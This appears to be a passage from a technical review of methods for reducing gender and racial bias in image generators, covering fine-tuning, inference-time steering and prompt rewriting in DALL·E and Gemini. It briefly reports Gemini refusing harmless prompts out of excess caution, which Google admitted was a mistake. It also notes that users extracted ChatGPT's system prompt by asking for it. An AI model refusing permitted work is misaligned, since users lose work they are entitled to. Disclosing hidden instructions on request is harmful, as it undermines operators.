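Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, did without a reference set for each prompt. They state the desired shares, let the model generate images, and adjust it until a classifier finds those shares. The loss has three parts:

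L = L_align + λ_img · L_img + λ_face · L_face

The alignment loss, L_align, moves a batch of images towards a target distribution. The classifier estimates the probability that each face is female, and the method assigns each face a target gender so that the total change in these probabilities is as small as possible. For example, if the probabilities are 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and the target distribution is half women, the face at 0.4 becomes the second woman because it needs the smallest change.

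A random batch from a balanced population seldom splits exactly in half, so Shen and colleagues average over many possible splits and drop images whose target is uncertain. With their batches of 24 and confidence threshold of 0.8, the ten faces the classifier ranks as most female get the target "female", the ten it ranks as most male get the target "male", and the four in the middle get no target. If all 24 faces are male, training therefore pushes ten of them towards female.

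L_img keeps each image similar to the one the untuned model makes from the same starting noise, and L_face keeps the faces close to real photographs. The method relaxes the similarity requirement where a face has to change.

To reduce this loss, training must work out how each network parameter affects the finished image. The exact calculation runs back through every sampling step:

dz_0/dθ = − Σ A_t · B_t · ∂ε_t/∂θ

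Here z_0 is the finished latent, θ stands for the parameters, ε_t is the noise prediction at step t and A_t is a known scaling factor. B_t captures how a change at step t alters all the later predictions. It contains long products of derivatives, which grow enormous and erratic for the noisiest steps. In a trial with the exact gradient, the loss hadn't fallen after 1,000 iterations. Shen and colleagues replaced B_t with the identity and A_t with 1:

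(dz_0/dθ)_adjusted = − Σ ∂ε_t/∂θ

This method treats the noisy image at each step as a fixed input. The resulting gradient is no longer exact, but the loss fell steadily during training with it.

One study tuned small add-on matrices in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 occupations and one prompt template, then tested the model on 50 other occupations. Its bias score is the absolute difference between the shares of two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups. A gender score of 0.67 means that the more common gender averages 83.5 percent of the images. With four racial groups the score can't exceed 0.5, so a racial score of 0.42 is close to the maximum.

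| Tuned for | Gender score | Race score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Some of the remaining gender score is sampling noise, because the gender test used only 60 images per prompt, and even a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.10 at that sample size. The other rows show that correcting one attribute doesn't correct another. Tuning for both gender and race also lowered the share of people classed as old from 20.2 to 14.7 percent. When Shen and colleagues added a target of 25 percent for that share, it rose to 24.8 percent without increasing the gender and race scores.

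Shen and colleagues' choice of which part of the model to tune had little effect on the gender score but more on the images. Tuning the denoising network instead of the text encoder gave a score of 0.22, but it sometimes spoiled skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and the lead author perceived as the other. A low score can therefore come from fooling the classifier rather than from generating a more balanced set of people, so Shen and colleagues recommend tuning the text encoder or the prompt.

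### Prompts that the tuning did not cover

The tuned model did worse on prompts that departed from the template. Shen and colleagues took 40 prompts from LAION captions, with no such prompts in the tuning data. The model tuned for both attributes averaged 0.32 for gender, twice its score on templated prompts. For race it averaged 0.30, down only from 0.39. Results for individual prompts varied widely:

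| Prompt | Gender, before and after | Race, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Farm equipment technician (template) | 0.95 → 0.10 | 0.48 → 0.11 |
| Electrical repairer (template) | 0.84 → 0.11 | 0.48 → 0.10 |
| Chef in a white coat | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.45 → 0.32 |
| Philosopher reading, oil painting | 0.80 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.31 |
| English writer and essayist | 0.86 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.38 |
| Portrait of a flamenco dancer | 0.76 → 0.59 | 0.47 → 0.38 |

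For the flamenco dancer prompt, one gender still made up about 80 percent of the images, down from 88. The correction for race carried over poorly to all four prompts outside the template, even where the correction for gender worked almost perfectly. On a prompt for a painting of a woman, the tuned model generated more Asian women but not more Black or Indian women.

One remedy is to tune on more kinds of prompt. Shen and colleagues added 250 sports prompts, 150 occupational prompts with a style or setting, and 40 descriptions of people. On new prompts of each kind, the gender score fell from 0.56 to 0.37 for sports, from 0.41 to 0.31 for styled occupations, and from 0.37 to 0.18 for descriptions. The gains for race were larger. But the gender score for plain occupations was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when the tuning covered only plain occupations, and the model seemed to blend male and female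 features more often. Broader coverage therefore helps, but the model doesn't learn a general rule that works equally well for every prompt.

### LightFair

Shen and colleagues' tuning took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors, mostly because each update requires a full sampling run. In *LightFair*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by adjusting the text encoder directly, using a single consumer graphics card. They report a quarter of the training burden of earlier methods.

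For an occupation such as "doctor", each round of tuning works as follows:

1. The current model generates images from prompts that name each group, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor".
2. A cross-attention step emphasises the person over the background.
3. CLIP's image encoder converts the images to embeddings, and the method averages them to get one centre for each group.
4. An update to the text encoder moves the neutral prompt's embedding so that it is equally similar to every centre.

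If s_i is the similarity between the neutral prompt and the centre of group i, and s̄ is the average over the |A| groups, the main loss is

ℓ_o = √[(1/|A|) · Σ (s_i − s̄)²]

ℓ_o is 0.02 when the similarities are 0.30 for men and 0.26 for women, and zero when they are equal. A second loss makes each group's own prompt match its images equally well, and a third keeps the neutral prompt close to the average of all the centres.

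During generation, the original encoder guides the first quarter of the denoising process and the tuned encoder guides the rest. An image's layout forms early, while gender is still almost invisible after 30 percent of the process. Switching encoders late therefore protects image quality, but once gendered features have formed, it is too late for the switch to change them.

Han and colleagues prove that equal distances in the embedding space produce equal group shares in the images. The proof assumes, among other things, that the probability of a group depends on distance in a simple way, but their results suggest that this is only roughly true. When they used the equal-distance loss alone, the gender score fell from 0.70 to 0.67. It fell to 0.34 only when they used all the components together.

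The main test used six occupations and 100 images per prompt, repeated five times. The scores use Shen and colleagues' formula, but the maximum for race is 0.67 because there are three racial groups.

| Test | SD 1.5, before and after | SD 2.1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, templated prompts | 0.73 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.33 |
| Race, templated prompts | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.63 → 0.40 |
| Gender, prompts from LAION captions | 0.61 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.34 |
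| Gender, two people | 0.35 → 0.13 | 0.65 → 0.54 |
| Gender, three people | 0.46 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.62 |

A score of 0.30 still means an average split of 65 to 35. On free-form prompts, LightFair removed only about a quarter of the gender bias in either version, and in version 2.1 it hardly affected images of groups.

*LightFair* compares its method with 15 others. Of these, Shen and colleagues' method had the lowest gender score on version 1.5, at 0.38. LightFair's lead over it is modest, given that the scores varied by 0.07 or 0.08 between repeats. For race the two methods were practically tied, at 0.18 and 0.20. Shen and colleagues measured 0.23 for gender in their own test, so the occupations, template and classifier affect the result about as much as the choice between these methods. LightFair's clearer advantages are that it needs less computation and gets better image scores, though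 some of those scores are based on CLIP similarities, which its tuning directly adjusts.

Han and colleagues also kept the guidance scale at 7.5 throughout, so their results can't show whether the correction holds at other scales. In the StayFair tests, the gender shares in images from another model with a tuned text encoder drifted as the scale changed.

### Generated images as training data

If a group is rare in the data, a developer can also use a generator to make more pictures of it, but whether this reduces the imbalance depends on the prompt. Suppose a dataset is 70 percent men and a generator trained on it produces 80 percent men from neutral prompts. Adding one generated image for each photograph raises the share of men to 75 percent, so a new model trained on the mixture starts from more skewed data.

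Generating images with prompts that name the underrepresented group can balance a dataset but introduce a new bias. For example, adding 600 generated images of female mechanics to 800 photographs of male mechanics and 200 of female mechanics brings the counts to 800 each, but three quarters of the images of women are then synthetic, while all the images of men are real. If the generator makes women look younger or cleaner than real mechanics, a model trained on this data will learn to associate those traits with women.

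Kim, Na and colleagues tested generated faces as a supplement to their FFHQ reference set. They prompted Stable Diffusion for 500 photos of men and 500 of women, balancing gender by design. Compared with the balanced photographs, these images had an FID of 95.63. The same number of images from a model trained only on the reference set scored 21.87, and an even mixture of the two sets of generated images scored 43.57. Kim, Na and colleagues blame biases in age and race that the prompts didn't control. That is plausible, but they didn't count the ages or races in the images, and differences in framing and style would also raise the FID. They also mixed finished images instead of training a model on the mixture, so the experiment is only an indirect test of generated training data.

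The two fine-tuning methods also use generated images, but in different ways. In Shen and colleagues' method, a classifier judges each image, and the model is not trained to copy its own output. What the model learns therefore depends on how the classifier distinguishes male, female, Black or Asian faces. Shen and colleagues warn that this could marginalise people with atypical features. LightFair instead uses the model's own pictures of "female doctor" to define a female doctor. It needs no outside photographs or gender classifier for tuning, but it depends on the model having learned to draw each group well from the original data. If those pictures are stereotyped, equal similarity to them could balance the counts and leave the stereotype in place. The encoder being tuned also helps generate the next round of pictures, so such an error could persist across rounds.

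## Balancing demographic groups while the image is generated

A fine-tuned model has one target distribution built into its weights, so changing the target means tuning it again. Inference-time mitigations act each time the model generates an image, so a user could ask for equal numbers of men and women in one batch and for the proportions of the national workforce in the next. Some of these methods alter the guidance formula, while others alter the network's internal features, the prompt's embedding or the cross-attention layers.

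### Adding a term to the guidance formula

An early method, Fair Diffusion, dates from 2023. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, describe it as an extension of classifier-free guidance:

ε̃ = ε(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε(z_t, prompt) − ε(z_t, ∅)] + γ(z_t, phrases)

Here z_t is the noisy latent. The new last term steers the image towards one phrase and away from another, such as towards "female person" and away from "male person". For each image, the program chooses at random whether to swap the two phrases. The network also has to predict the noise for each phrase, so it makes four predictions per step instead of two. A threshold limits the change to the parts of the latent that the phrases affect most, which keeps the rest of the picture largely unchanged. Safety guidance uses the same idea to steer images away from sexual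 or violent content.

Friedrich and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with about 150 occupations and 250 images for each. They treated any share of women between 46 and 54 percent as fair. They separated occupations that were mostly female in the training data from those that were mostly male, so that opposite skews would not cancel out. The median share of women was within the fair range for both groups. Results varied between occupations, however, and a median can be within the range even if half the occupations are outside it. "Dishwasher" was one outlier, since the word also names a machine.

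The method depends on phrases the model can interpret. Instructions that used "non-binary person" gave unreliable results, and none of the four alternative wordings brought both sets of occupations into the fair range.

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) later reported larger errors. In its tests, Fair Diffusion raised the share of women among pilots from 15 to 73.9 percent, far past parity, but raised the share of men among nurses only from 0.7 to 16.2 percent. A correction of fixed strength is probably too strong for some occupations and too weak for others. Fair Diffusion also overrode explicit requests. When the prompt specified a man, only 47 percent of the images showed one. Fair Diffusion can use a lookup table to decide which prompts to correct, so a table that skipped prompts specifying a gender would avoid this error.

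### Steering a batch with a classifier

Fair Diffusion assigns each image a gender before denoising begins, regardless of the face the starting noise would have produced. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) examined how such assignments affect the images. They took female faces from a model trained on celebrity photographs, sorted them by how confidently a classifier labelled them female, and steered them towards male. The less confidently labelled half changed easily, while the other half came out distorted. Steering takes effect only after some denoising, and by then some faces already have strongly gendered features.

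Their own method steers a whole batch towards a target and leaves open which images change. At each denoising step, the program

1. reads each image's features from the narrowest layer of the denoising network, known as h-space
2. estimates each person's gender from those features with a linear classifier
3. averages the estimates to get the batch's distribution, p̂
4. adjusts the features to bring p̂ closer to the target, p_ref
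5. finishes the noise prediction with the adjusted features.

The adjustment is

h̃ = h − λ · ∇_h L(p̂, p_ref)

where h stands for the features, L is the chi-square distance between the two distributions and λ sets the strength. If q is the estimated probability that an image shows a woman, a linear classifier makes the adjustment proportional to q(1 − q). An undecided face with q = 0.5 therefore moves about five times as far as one with q = 0.95, and the images that are easiest to change do most of the changing.

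Parihar and colleagues measured bias with the fairness discrepancy, the distance between a classifier's average output and equal shares for every group. For two groups, dividing it by √2 gives each group's gap from 50%. On the celebrity model, the gap for gender was 12.6 points without steering, 8.0 when they steered images individually and 3.5 when they steered the batch. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, batch steering reduced the gender gap from 25 points to 1 for doctors and from 17 to 7 for firefighters. It reduced racial bias less, with the discrepancy for doctors falling from 0.356 to 0.191.

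The method needs a fairly large batch of images. On the celebrity model, the remaining gender gap was 3.3 points with batches of 100 and 7.6 points with batches of two. With a single image, the only way to match an even split is to generate a face that the classifier scores as equally likely to belong to each group, so the method is of little use to someone who wants just one image.

### Clusters in place of labels

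SelfDebias also steers the batch, but it doesn't use gender or race labels. In *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas first generate 2,000 images from a prompt and convert them to CLIP embeddings. They train a small network to predict these embeddings from the h-space features, then group the predictions into clusters. Faces divide most clearly into two clusters that roughly match men and women. The program can split each cluster further.

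During generation, it estimates the probability that an image belongs to cluster j:

p_j = exp(α · cos(ẑ, c_j)) / Σ_k exp(α · cos(ẑ, c_k))

where ẑ is the image's predicted embedding, c_j is the centre of the cluster and α controls how sharply the method distinguishes clusters. Averaging over the batch gives the shares P_j. The method then adjusts the features, as in Balancing Act, to reduce

L = Σ_j P_j · log(P_j / U_j)

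where U_j is the target share. With two clusters, each target is one half. With further splits, smaller clusters get lower targets.

With two clusters, the gap for gender was below 1 point. The version with more clusters was meant to balance race and age too, but it reduced the discrepancy only from 0.387 to 0.237 for race and from 0.488 to 0.272 for age. Balancing Act, which has labels, reached 0.188 for race and 0.194 for age. One cluster contained mostly men, another people with darker skin and a third mostly people with Asian features, while the remaining two were mixed. This may explain the remaining discrepancy, since giving these clusters equal shares does not ensure that racial groups are equally represented.

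Vardhana and colleagues also applied the clusters from the prompt "a photo of a person" to prompts for four occupations. Gender skew, measured from 0 (balanced) to 1 (a single gender), fell from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors and from 0.58 to 0.22 for analysts, so the clusters also worked for prompts they did not come from.

Because the method works without labels, it could correct skews nobody thought to list, but the evidence for this is weak. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", 20 of 32 images contained no people before steering and 16 of 32 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear why half of all peaceful scenes should include people. Clustering can find differences between images, but someone still has to decide which of them should be balanced.

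### Editing the prompt's embedding

A simpler approach alters the prompt's embedding once, before denoising begins, and then lets the model run as usual. For FairImagen, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, start with a small set of example prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer". From these they calculate a set of directions P to keep, by minimising

−Tr(Pᵀ Σ P) + λ · ‖B P‖²

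The matrix Σ describes how the example embeddings vary, and B is built from the embeddings of each group. The first term favours directions that preserve the differences between prompts, while the second penalises directions that carry group information. The program then replaces the embedding E with

E′ = P Pᵀ E

If an embedding had only two coordinates, one for occupation and one for gender, removing gender could turn "nurse" from (0.8, 0.3) into (0.8, 0). Real embeddings don't keep gender in a separate coordinate, so removing gender also removes some other meaning.

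The projection alone tends to produce bland, neutral faces, so FairImagen puts some group information back at random:

E″ = E′ + η · δ · ν_g

Here ν_g points from the overall average towards group g, δ is a random draw from the strengths found in the example prompts, and η sets the amount of noise.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3, generating 12 images for each of 100 occupations. Their fairness score rose from 0.167 to 0.560 for gender and from 0.193 to 0.389 for race. With two groups, the score equals 1 minus twice the gap from parity, so the gender gap shrank from about 42 percentage points to 22. If they scored each occupation separately, part of the remaining gap is due to chance, because even a balanced model would average an 11-point gap with 12 images.

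Naming a group in each prompt by hand worked better, scoring 0.732 for gender, a gap of about 13 points. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because it takes so much manual work. It is still a serious alternative, since adding a word to a prompt requires no access to the model's embeddings. However, FairImagen kept more of the expected men for prompts such as "the Pope" and "a middle ages blacksmith", where the hand-written prompts introduced some women.

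Gaintseva and colleagues later ran FairImagen on Stable Diffusion XL. Pooling the images for all occupations gave a gap of 9.8 points, but measuring each occupation separately and averaging the results gave 37.2, which corresponds to a split of about 87 to 13. The pooled figure hid most of the bias because opposite skews cancelled out.

### Changing the cross-attention layers

EquiSteer intervenes in cross-attention, where the prompt influences the image. It compares the cross-attention outputs within each of 126 pairs of prompts, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach", to compute a steering vector s_a for each gender a at every layer and denoising step.

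To decide whether a new prompt already names a gender, the program checks one layer at the first step:

d_a = max_k ⟨c_k, s_a⟩

Here c_k is the layer's output at position k in the image, and the angle brackets denote how strongly it points along the steering vector. The threshold is midway between the average values for neutral and gendered prompts. The method leaves a prompt unaltered if its value for either gender exceeds the threshold.

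For the remaining prompts, the program picks a gender at random and changes the output c at every layer and step:

c′ = (I − U Uᵀ) c

c″ = c′ + α_a · s_a

The columns of U span the steering vectors, so the first line removes any gender signal already there. The second line adds the chosen gender at α_a, its average strength when a prompt names that gender. The program then rescales the output to its original length. Each image gets its own random draw, so the method does not require a batch.

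The main test covered eight occupations, with 1,000 images for each. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average gap fell from 40.3 to 5.1 points, and the share of men among nurses rose from 0.7 to 43.2 percent. The gap fell from 38.1 to 7.5 points in Stable Diffusion XL and from 47.3 to 9.7 in SANA, a newer model. When the prompt named a gender, about 99 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 still showed that gender.

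The figure of 5.1 points is doubtful, however. Gaintseva and colleagues also tested how the threshold affects the result, using 100 images per occupation.

| Threshold, relative to the default | Gap for neutral prompts | Images that kept a requested man | Images that kept a requested woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| 1 (default) | 25.3 | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| 1.5 | 12.8 | 99.0% | 93.2% |
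| 2 | 11.3 | 96.0% | 88.0% |

At the default setting, the gap was five times as large as in the main test. The smaller sample can't explain this, because chance would add only about 4 points even to a perfectly balanced set of images. In a further experiment, adding the threshold check reduced the gap from 9.5 to 5.1 points, which is also puzzling because the check can only switch corrections off. The table shows a more plausible pattern, in which a higher threshold allows more corrections but overrides more explicit requests.

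The method also works less well on prompts with two people. The gap in SANA fell only from 29.5 to 15.5 points, and the single check can't treat "a male doctor" and "a nurse" in the same scene differently.

### Residual bias and image quality compared

Two tests of gender bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5 allow some direct comparisons. One used generic prompts for a person, and the other used the eight occupations. The gaps are in percentage points. CMMD and FID both compare the generated images with a reference set, but CMMD uses CLIP's image features. Lower scores are better for both.

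| Method | Gap, generic person | FID | Gap, eight occupations | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 22.4 | 72.37 | 40.3 | 0.532 |
| Fair Diffusion | 16.1 | 71.22 | 16.7 | 0.586 |
| Balancing Act | 1.7 | 70.69 | not tested | not tested |
| SelfDebias, two clusters | 0.6 | 70.52 | not tested | not tested |
| SelfDebias, more clusters | 1.1 | 87.08 | not tested | not tested |
| Weak guidance | not tested | not tested | 16.7 | 0.509 |
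| EquiSteer | not tested | not tested | 5.1 (25.3 in the threshold test) | 0.519 |

Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the two tests used different prompts and classifiers. Even within the first column, the difference of about one point between SelfDebias and Balancing Act means little, because Vardhana and colleagues copied the results for the other methods from Parihar and colleagues. FairImagen is not in the table because its main results are for Stable Diffusion 3.

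In most rows, the quality scores indicate little loss of image quality, but they can miss visible flaws. Parihar and colleagues calculated FID against a balanced reference set, so a more balanced output can score better even if its individual pictures are worse. In their test on celebrity faces, a method that edited the h-space features directly had the best FID and almost no gender gap, yet its images had visible artefacts. They also found that stronger batch steering reduced bias further but made the images worse.

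Gaintseva and colleagues calculated CMMD on captions from COCO, a general collection of photographs. Many of these captions mention no people or already specify gender, so EquiSteer probably altered only some of the images. If so, the score understates the loss of quality in the images it did alter.

Adding more clusters in SelfDebias worsened image quality, raising FID from 70.5 with two clusters to 87.1. FairImagen's gender correction lowered an automatic quality rating from 0.574 to 0.541 and the score for how well images matched their prompts from 0.785 to 0.771. Correcting gender and race together also changed the backgrounds and style of some pictures.

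How much these methods reduce diversity within each group is largely unknown. The main results for all five methods count groups but don't measure depiction bias or how much people within a group differ. The closest evidence is one pair of firefighter images made with FairImagen. The man had a beard when the program added noise and was clean-shaven when it did not, which Fu and colleagues interpret as a loss of natural variation.

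### Groups that are rare in the training data

An inference-time method can change how often a model depicts a group, but it can't add images of that group to the training data. Vardhana and colleagues acknowledge that SelfDebias works only for concepts the model already generates. If a prompt produces seven male nurses per thousand images, the 2,000 starting images would include about 14, which may be too few to form a cluster. Using clusters from a more general prompt avoids this problem for gender, but not for groups that are rare under every prompt.

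A model can sometimes generate groups that are missing from its usual output. CLIP detected no heavy people in the 1,000 images SANA made from neutral prompts for each of the eight occupations. With EquiSteer, their share rose to between 3 and 32 percent, depending on the occupation. Steering with words can therefore add groups that clustering would miss, but some associations hardly change. In Stable Diffusion XL, the correction only reduced the share of technicians with an average build from 100 to 97 percent.

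Parihar and colleagues tested a harder demand by asking the celebrity model for mostly minority faces.

| Target | Gap after batch steering |
|---|---|
| 50% men | 3.5 points |
| 80% men | 11.9 points |
| 50% Black people | 8.0 points |
| 90% Black people | 23.0 points |

Both groups were minorities in the training data, so a shortage of examples may have limited the method. The more extreme targets were also further from the model's usual output, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

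A model trained on few pictures of a group could plausibly draw its members poorly or make them look alike, and steering would then produce more of these flawed images. The five studies did not test this directly, but one experiment offers some evidence against it. Parihar and colleagues trained a race classifier on 10,000 White and 1,000 Black faces, then added 9,000 generated Black faces.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
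|---|---|---|
| Black women | 75.8% | 91.0% |
| Black men | 70.3% | 90.7% |
| White women | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| White men | 99.9% | 97.7% |

The generated faces were evidently good enough to be useful, but the experiment did not include a classifier that gave more weight to the original 1,000 faces. The gain may therefore have come from the balance between groups rather than from any variety in the new pictures.

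To measure how much scarcity matters, researchers would have to train the same generator on data with different shares of a group and apply the same mitigation to each version. All five studies used existing generators without changing their training data.

### Errors in the helper models

Each method also needs a way to tell the groups apart, which introduces a second set of training data. Parihar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on celebrity photographs was ineffective at steering Stable Diffusion because the photographs differed too much from the generated images. They trained another on 10,000 images that Stable Diffusion had made from the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". This fixed the mismatch, but any stereotypes in the generated images could carry over, as with LightFair, though nobody has tested whether they do.

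FairImagen shows how even a small set of examples can introduce bias. The prompts used to find its gender directions mostly concerned men. As a result, images of firefighters still showed more men than women when the added noise was zero, and balancing them required a stronger push towards women. Fu and colleagues also warn that their method inherits CLIP's biases and can't remove those tied to a word's meaning. They did not measure how much bias this leaves.

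EquiSteer steers image generation without an outside classifier, but Gaintseva and colleagues needed one to count the results. In Stable Diffusion XL's images of doctors, CLIP detected glasses in 9.8 percent, while BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, detected them in 88.1 percent. An even split would therefore require many more images with glasses by CLIP's count but far fewer by BLIP's. Gaintseva and colleagues consider BLIP more reliable for detecting glasses.

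Even with BLIP, it is unclear whether EquiSteer balanced glasses in SANA. The gap falls from 23.4 to 17.5 points in the summary, but grows by 8.6 points on average in the results for individual occupations.

A poor classifier can also hide an improvement. For body type in Stable Diffusion XL, the gap after EquiSteer was 22.0 points when CLIP labeled the images but 9.8 when GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o's labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. The measured residual bias depends heavily on the classifier, especially for attributes other than gender.

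### The case for leaving the weights alone

Friedrich and colleagues argue for correcting bias at inference time because people disagree about what is fair. If fairness had to come from the training data, each definition of it would need its own data set and model. With Fair Diffusion, a user can change a 50:50 split to 70:30 by changing one probability. They also doubt that anyone can build a data set free of bias, and point out that OpenAI's filtered version of GLIDE remained biased and generalised less well.

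These methods take less preparation than fine-tuning. Fair Diffusion requires only choosing the phrases, and EquiSteer needs only short lists of prompts and some test images. SelfDebias requires 2,000 images and Balancing Act 10,000, which is still modest next to the 48 hours on eight processors that Shen and colleagues needed for fine-tuning. The results are not necessarily worse, either. In the test on eight occupations, the fine-tuned model left a gap of 26.4 points, slightly more than EquiSteer left in its less favourable run. Shen and colleagues found much smaller gaps in their own tests, so this ranking may not hold for other prompts.

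All five methods need access to the model's embeddings, features or noise predictions, which customers of closed commercial services normally lack. A user can choose a target that makes the skew worse, a risk that Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge. They think that every component of the system may need correcting, and do not present Fair Diffusion as a replacement for better data.

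## Prompt rewriting in commercial image generators

Customers of closed services can't edit embeddings or steer the sampler, but they can add words to a prompt. In the FairImagen tests, this worked better than editing the embedding. Commercial services can do it automatically by having a language model add details such as the person's gender and ethnicity to a neutral prompt before it reaches the image model. A company can revise this inference-time mitigation by editing a few lines of instructions.

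### From a short request to a detailed prompt

OpenAI documented the method for DALL·E 3, which it connected to ChatGPT in 2023. One of its examples is the request "A portrait of a veterinarian", which passes through four steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the request along with standing instructions from OpenAI, known as the system prompt.
2. It checks whether the request leaves the person's appearance open, as this one does.
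3. It writes a longer prompt, which might describe a Black woman in her forties holding a cat in a bright clinic. For the next image it might describe an East Asian man.
4. DALL·E 3 draws the person in the longer prompt.

If the request had specified a white veterinarian, ChatGPT should have left that detail alone.

A short formula shows where bias can remain. Let r be the share of requests to which the language model adds a gender, q the share of those additions that specify a man, and p the share of men the image model draws from unchanged prompts. If the image model always follows the prompt, the final share of men is

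r · q + (1 − r) · p

Suppose the image model alone draws 80 percent men, and a language model rewrites some requests to specify a man or a woman equally often. Rewriting 90 percent of the requests gives 53 percent men, while rewriting 40 percent gives 68 percent. The image model's bias remains in the requests the language model does not rewrite. The language model can also add its own bias. If it specifies a man in 70 percent of its rewrites, the result is 71 percent men even when it rewrites 90 percent of the requests.

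The effect of adding words to a prompt varies by model. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral prompts with prompts worded to encourage diversity, using five occupations and five models, including DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 4. Some models produced more varied people, some overcorrected until the people were unrealistically uniform, and some hardly responded.

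### The 2022 change to DALL·E 2

OpenAI introduced a correction for DALL·E 2 in 2022. Its announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, describes a technique that acted "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. The announcement does not explain how the technique worked. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

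This twelvefold increase is hard to interpret without a starting figure. It could be a rise from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, at most 8.3 percent of the judgements can have been favourable before the change, so users rarely judged the original images to be diverse. The ratio doesn't measure how many women or Black people appeared afterwards, or whether any group reached a fair share. A user might say that a set of ten firefighters included diverse people even if nine were white men. OpenAI also didn't report the number of users or prompts.

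### DALL·E 3 and its rewriting rule

Early images from DALL·E 3 mostly showed people who looked White, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make its descriptions of people more diverse. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* quotes a rule for professions and other subjects with traditional biases, which requires that "gender and race are specified and in an unbiased way". Users obtained the instructions by asking ChatGPT for them, and different accounts received the same text, which suggests that it was genuine.

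OpenAI compared six configurations, with and without the tuned instructions and with and without a second language model that rewrote ChatGPT's prompt again.

| Instructions | No second rewriting | Second rewriting by GPT-4 | Second rewriting by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (deployed) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that reflect how OpenAI wanted the system to behave, and they are meaningful only relative to one another. Tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points, while rewriting the prompt a second time raised it by 10 to 13. OpenAI chose the version that scored 64.0 because of trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience. That version achieved about a fifth of the best configuration's improvement.

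As OpenAI describes them, its bias tests checked whether ChatGPT rewrote the right prompts and which races and genders it added, so the scores are weak evidence of who appeared in the pictures. OpenAI's 2025 test did count people, and 86 percent of those DALL·E 3 drew were male. If ChatGPT's additions were evenly split between men and women and DALL·E 3 followed them, ChatGPT could have added a gender to at most 28 percent of requests, even if unchanged prompts produced only men. Either ChatGPT applied the rule inconsistently or OpenAI had changed it by then. Outside researchers also found gender skew in DALL·E 3. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) compared DALL·E 3, Meta's Emu and two open models, using 50 images for each of 30 professions, and found that none was clearly the least biased.

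Rewriting can also add too much. OpenAI acknowledged that early versions sometimes put people into scenes that didn't call for them. In one example, rewriting a prompt about tiny potato kings added a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading a newspaper changed the park behind him as well as his ethnicity. Details can also spread from one person to another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian but didn't specify the ethnicity of the violinist beside him, the violinist tended to look Asian too, though describing the guitarist as "African" did not have the same effect.

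### Gemini in February 2024

Google's attempt to diversify its images failed much more publicly. In early February 2024, it added image generation to its Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, it suspended the generation of images of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by the app's apparent refusal to draw white people.

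Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog would probably not want to see only one ethnicity, he explained, but requests for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should have produced accurate pictures.

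The tuning did not allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said that Google had not wanted the app to refuse to draw any particular group. Google first switched off images of people, and promised significant improvements and extensive testing before restoring them. Raghavan's account includes no error rates and does not describe a technical repair.

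The incident is often treated as a failure of prompt rewriting, but Raghavan refers only to "tuning", which could mean instructions for rewriting prompts, further training of a model, or both.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

In its 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI found much better balance in groups than in pictures of individuals. Men made up 79 percent of the individuals but 56 percent of the people in groups. OpenAI also reported the Shannon entropy, which for two genders is

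H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of men. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. The score was 0.95 for groups but only 0.27 for individuals, which corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. A 79 to 21 split would score 0.74, so the typical prompt for one person appears to have been much more skewed than the overall count suggests.

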